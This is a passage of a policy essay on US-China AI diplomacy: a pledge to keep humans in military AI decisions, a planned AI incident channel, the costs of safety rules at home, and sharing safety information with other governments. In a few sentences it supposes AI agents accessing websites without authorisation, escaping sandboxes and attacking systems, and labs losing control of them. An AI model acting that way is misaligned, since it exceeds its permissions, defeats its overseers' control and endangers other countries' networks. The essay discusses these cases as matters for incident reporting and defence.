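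After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account quoted by Rediff was more general and referred to keeping AI "under human control" (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither country can check whether the other keeps such a promise.

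The channel needs a threshold for which incidents it covers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggests an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An event like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

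Triolo adds that each government must first require its own labs to report incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but that rule seems designed for victims and may not cover a lab whose agent breaks into someone else's system. Officials at either end of the channel could therefore have nothing to report because they don't know about an incident.

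A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and Beijing declined. An AI channel run by technical staff might be easier to keep open during a crisis, since a call wouldn't have to carry a political message. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

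### Do duties at home only help rivals?

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The argument is that a democracy can slow its own labs but not China's, so every requirement it imposes gives China an advantage, and less careful developers may end up in the lead.

How much a duty would reduce the lead over Chinese labs depends on what it requires. A six-month halt to all training would use up most of the eight-month lead estimated in May if Chinese labs kept going. A 30-day test before release would reduce the lead much less, because the lab could keep training its next model during the test, and a quarterly report would have almost no effect.

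Chinese labs are regulated too. They must satisfy censors before a public launch, yet they have stayed within months of the frontier. This is evidence against the idea that any requirement before release is enough to make labs lose the AI race. It doesn't prove that regulation is harmless, since Chinese labs might have caught up without it. Beijing can also waive a rule for a favoured lab overnight, while an American company has to wait for Congress or a court.

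Some duties would help labs in democracies compete. If a rival can steal a model's weights or copy its abilities through thousands of false accounts, requiring labs to protect their weights and detect such accounts preserves their lead. Labs could also learn from incident reports about attacks on other labs. Competition remains a strong argument against a long pause by one country, so serious proposals for a pause usually depend on an agreement that includes China and some way to detect hidden training. Detection would rely partly on counting chips, which would become less reliable as China makes more of its own.

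### Should democracies share safety information?

People who oppose sharing safety information worry that an authoritarian government will use it for attacks or repression. A list of unpatched flaws in an American power company's software would help a Chinese hacker. Even a method for keeping a model obedient could help a ruler make a surveillance system follow orders that a human officer might refuse.

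But a government can share information selectively. It can say that an agent has escaped and which systems it is attacking, so that the other side doesn't mistake an accident for a deliberate strike. It can describe how to build a better sandbox without revealing how a particular model got out of one. It should keep test questions about pathogens and details of unpatched flaws secret.

Nuclear history gives some support for this. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to do the same, because a rogue Soviet officer was as dangerous to Americans as to anyone, and they could encourage this without handing over the design. The comparison is weaker for AI, because describing a technique often gives most of it away.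 Still, a lab anywhere that loses control of a capable agent could endanger every country's networks.

Beijing could also use sharing as leverage, by offering incident reports in return for more Nvidia chips or stopping the talks whenever Washington tightens an export control. Keeping chip policy out of the talks, as Bessent did, makes this less likely. It would also help if the administration told a congressional committee what it shares, because otherwise Chinese officials would know more than American legislators about some American incidents.

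### Elected governments that weaken their own checks

Some countries are hard to classify as democratic or authoritarian. In 2022 the European Parliament called Hungary a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy" because Viktor Orbán's government had weakened the courts and the press, but voters removed him in April 2026. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, classifies India as an electoral autocracy, but the Indian government rejects such ratings and points to its competitive elections. V-Dem's harsher view lost some support in 2024, when India's ruling party unexpectedly lost its majority in parliament.

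A lab or an ally deciding what to share with such a country can ask narrower questions than whether it is a democracy: whether a court can overturn an order for a company's data, whether a newspaper can report that the police misused a model without losing its licence, and whether anyone outside the executive sees the test results. A country might do well enough on these questions to receive incident warnings but not early access to a model that is good at hacking.

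The United States has a mixed record on the same questions. Its courts blocked some of the measures against Anthropic, and its press revealed the request to keep models from AISI. But the administration withheld the testing framework from the public and stopped its testing centre from publishing. An ally that applied the test honestly might trust American courts and newspapers more than it trusts the officials who would receive the information.
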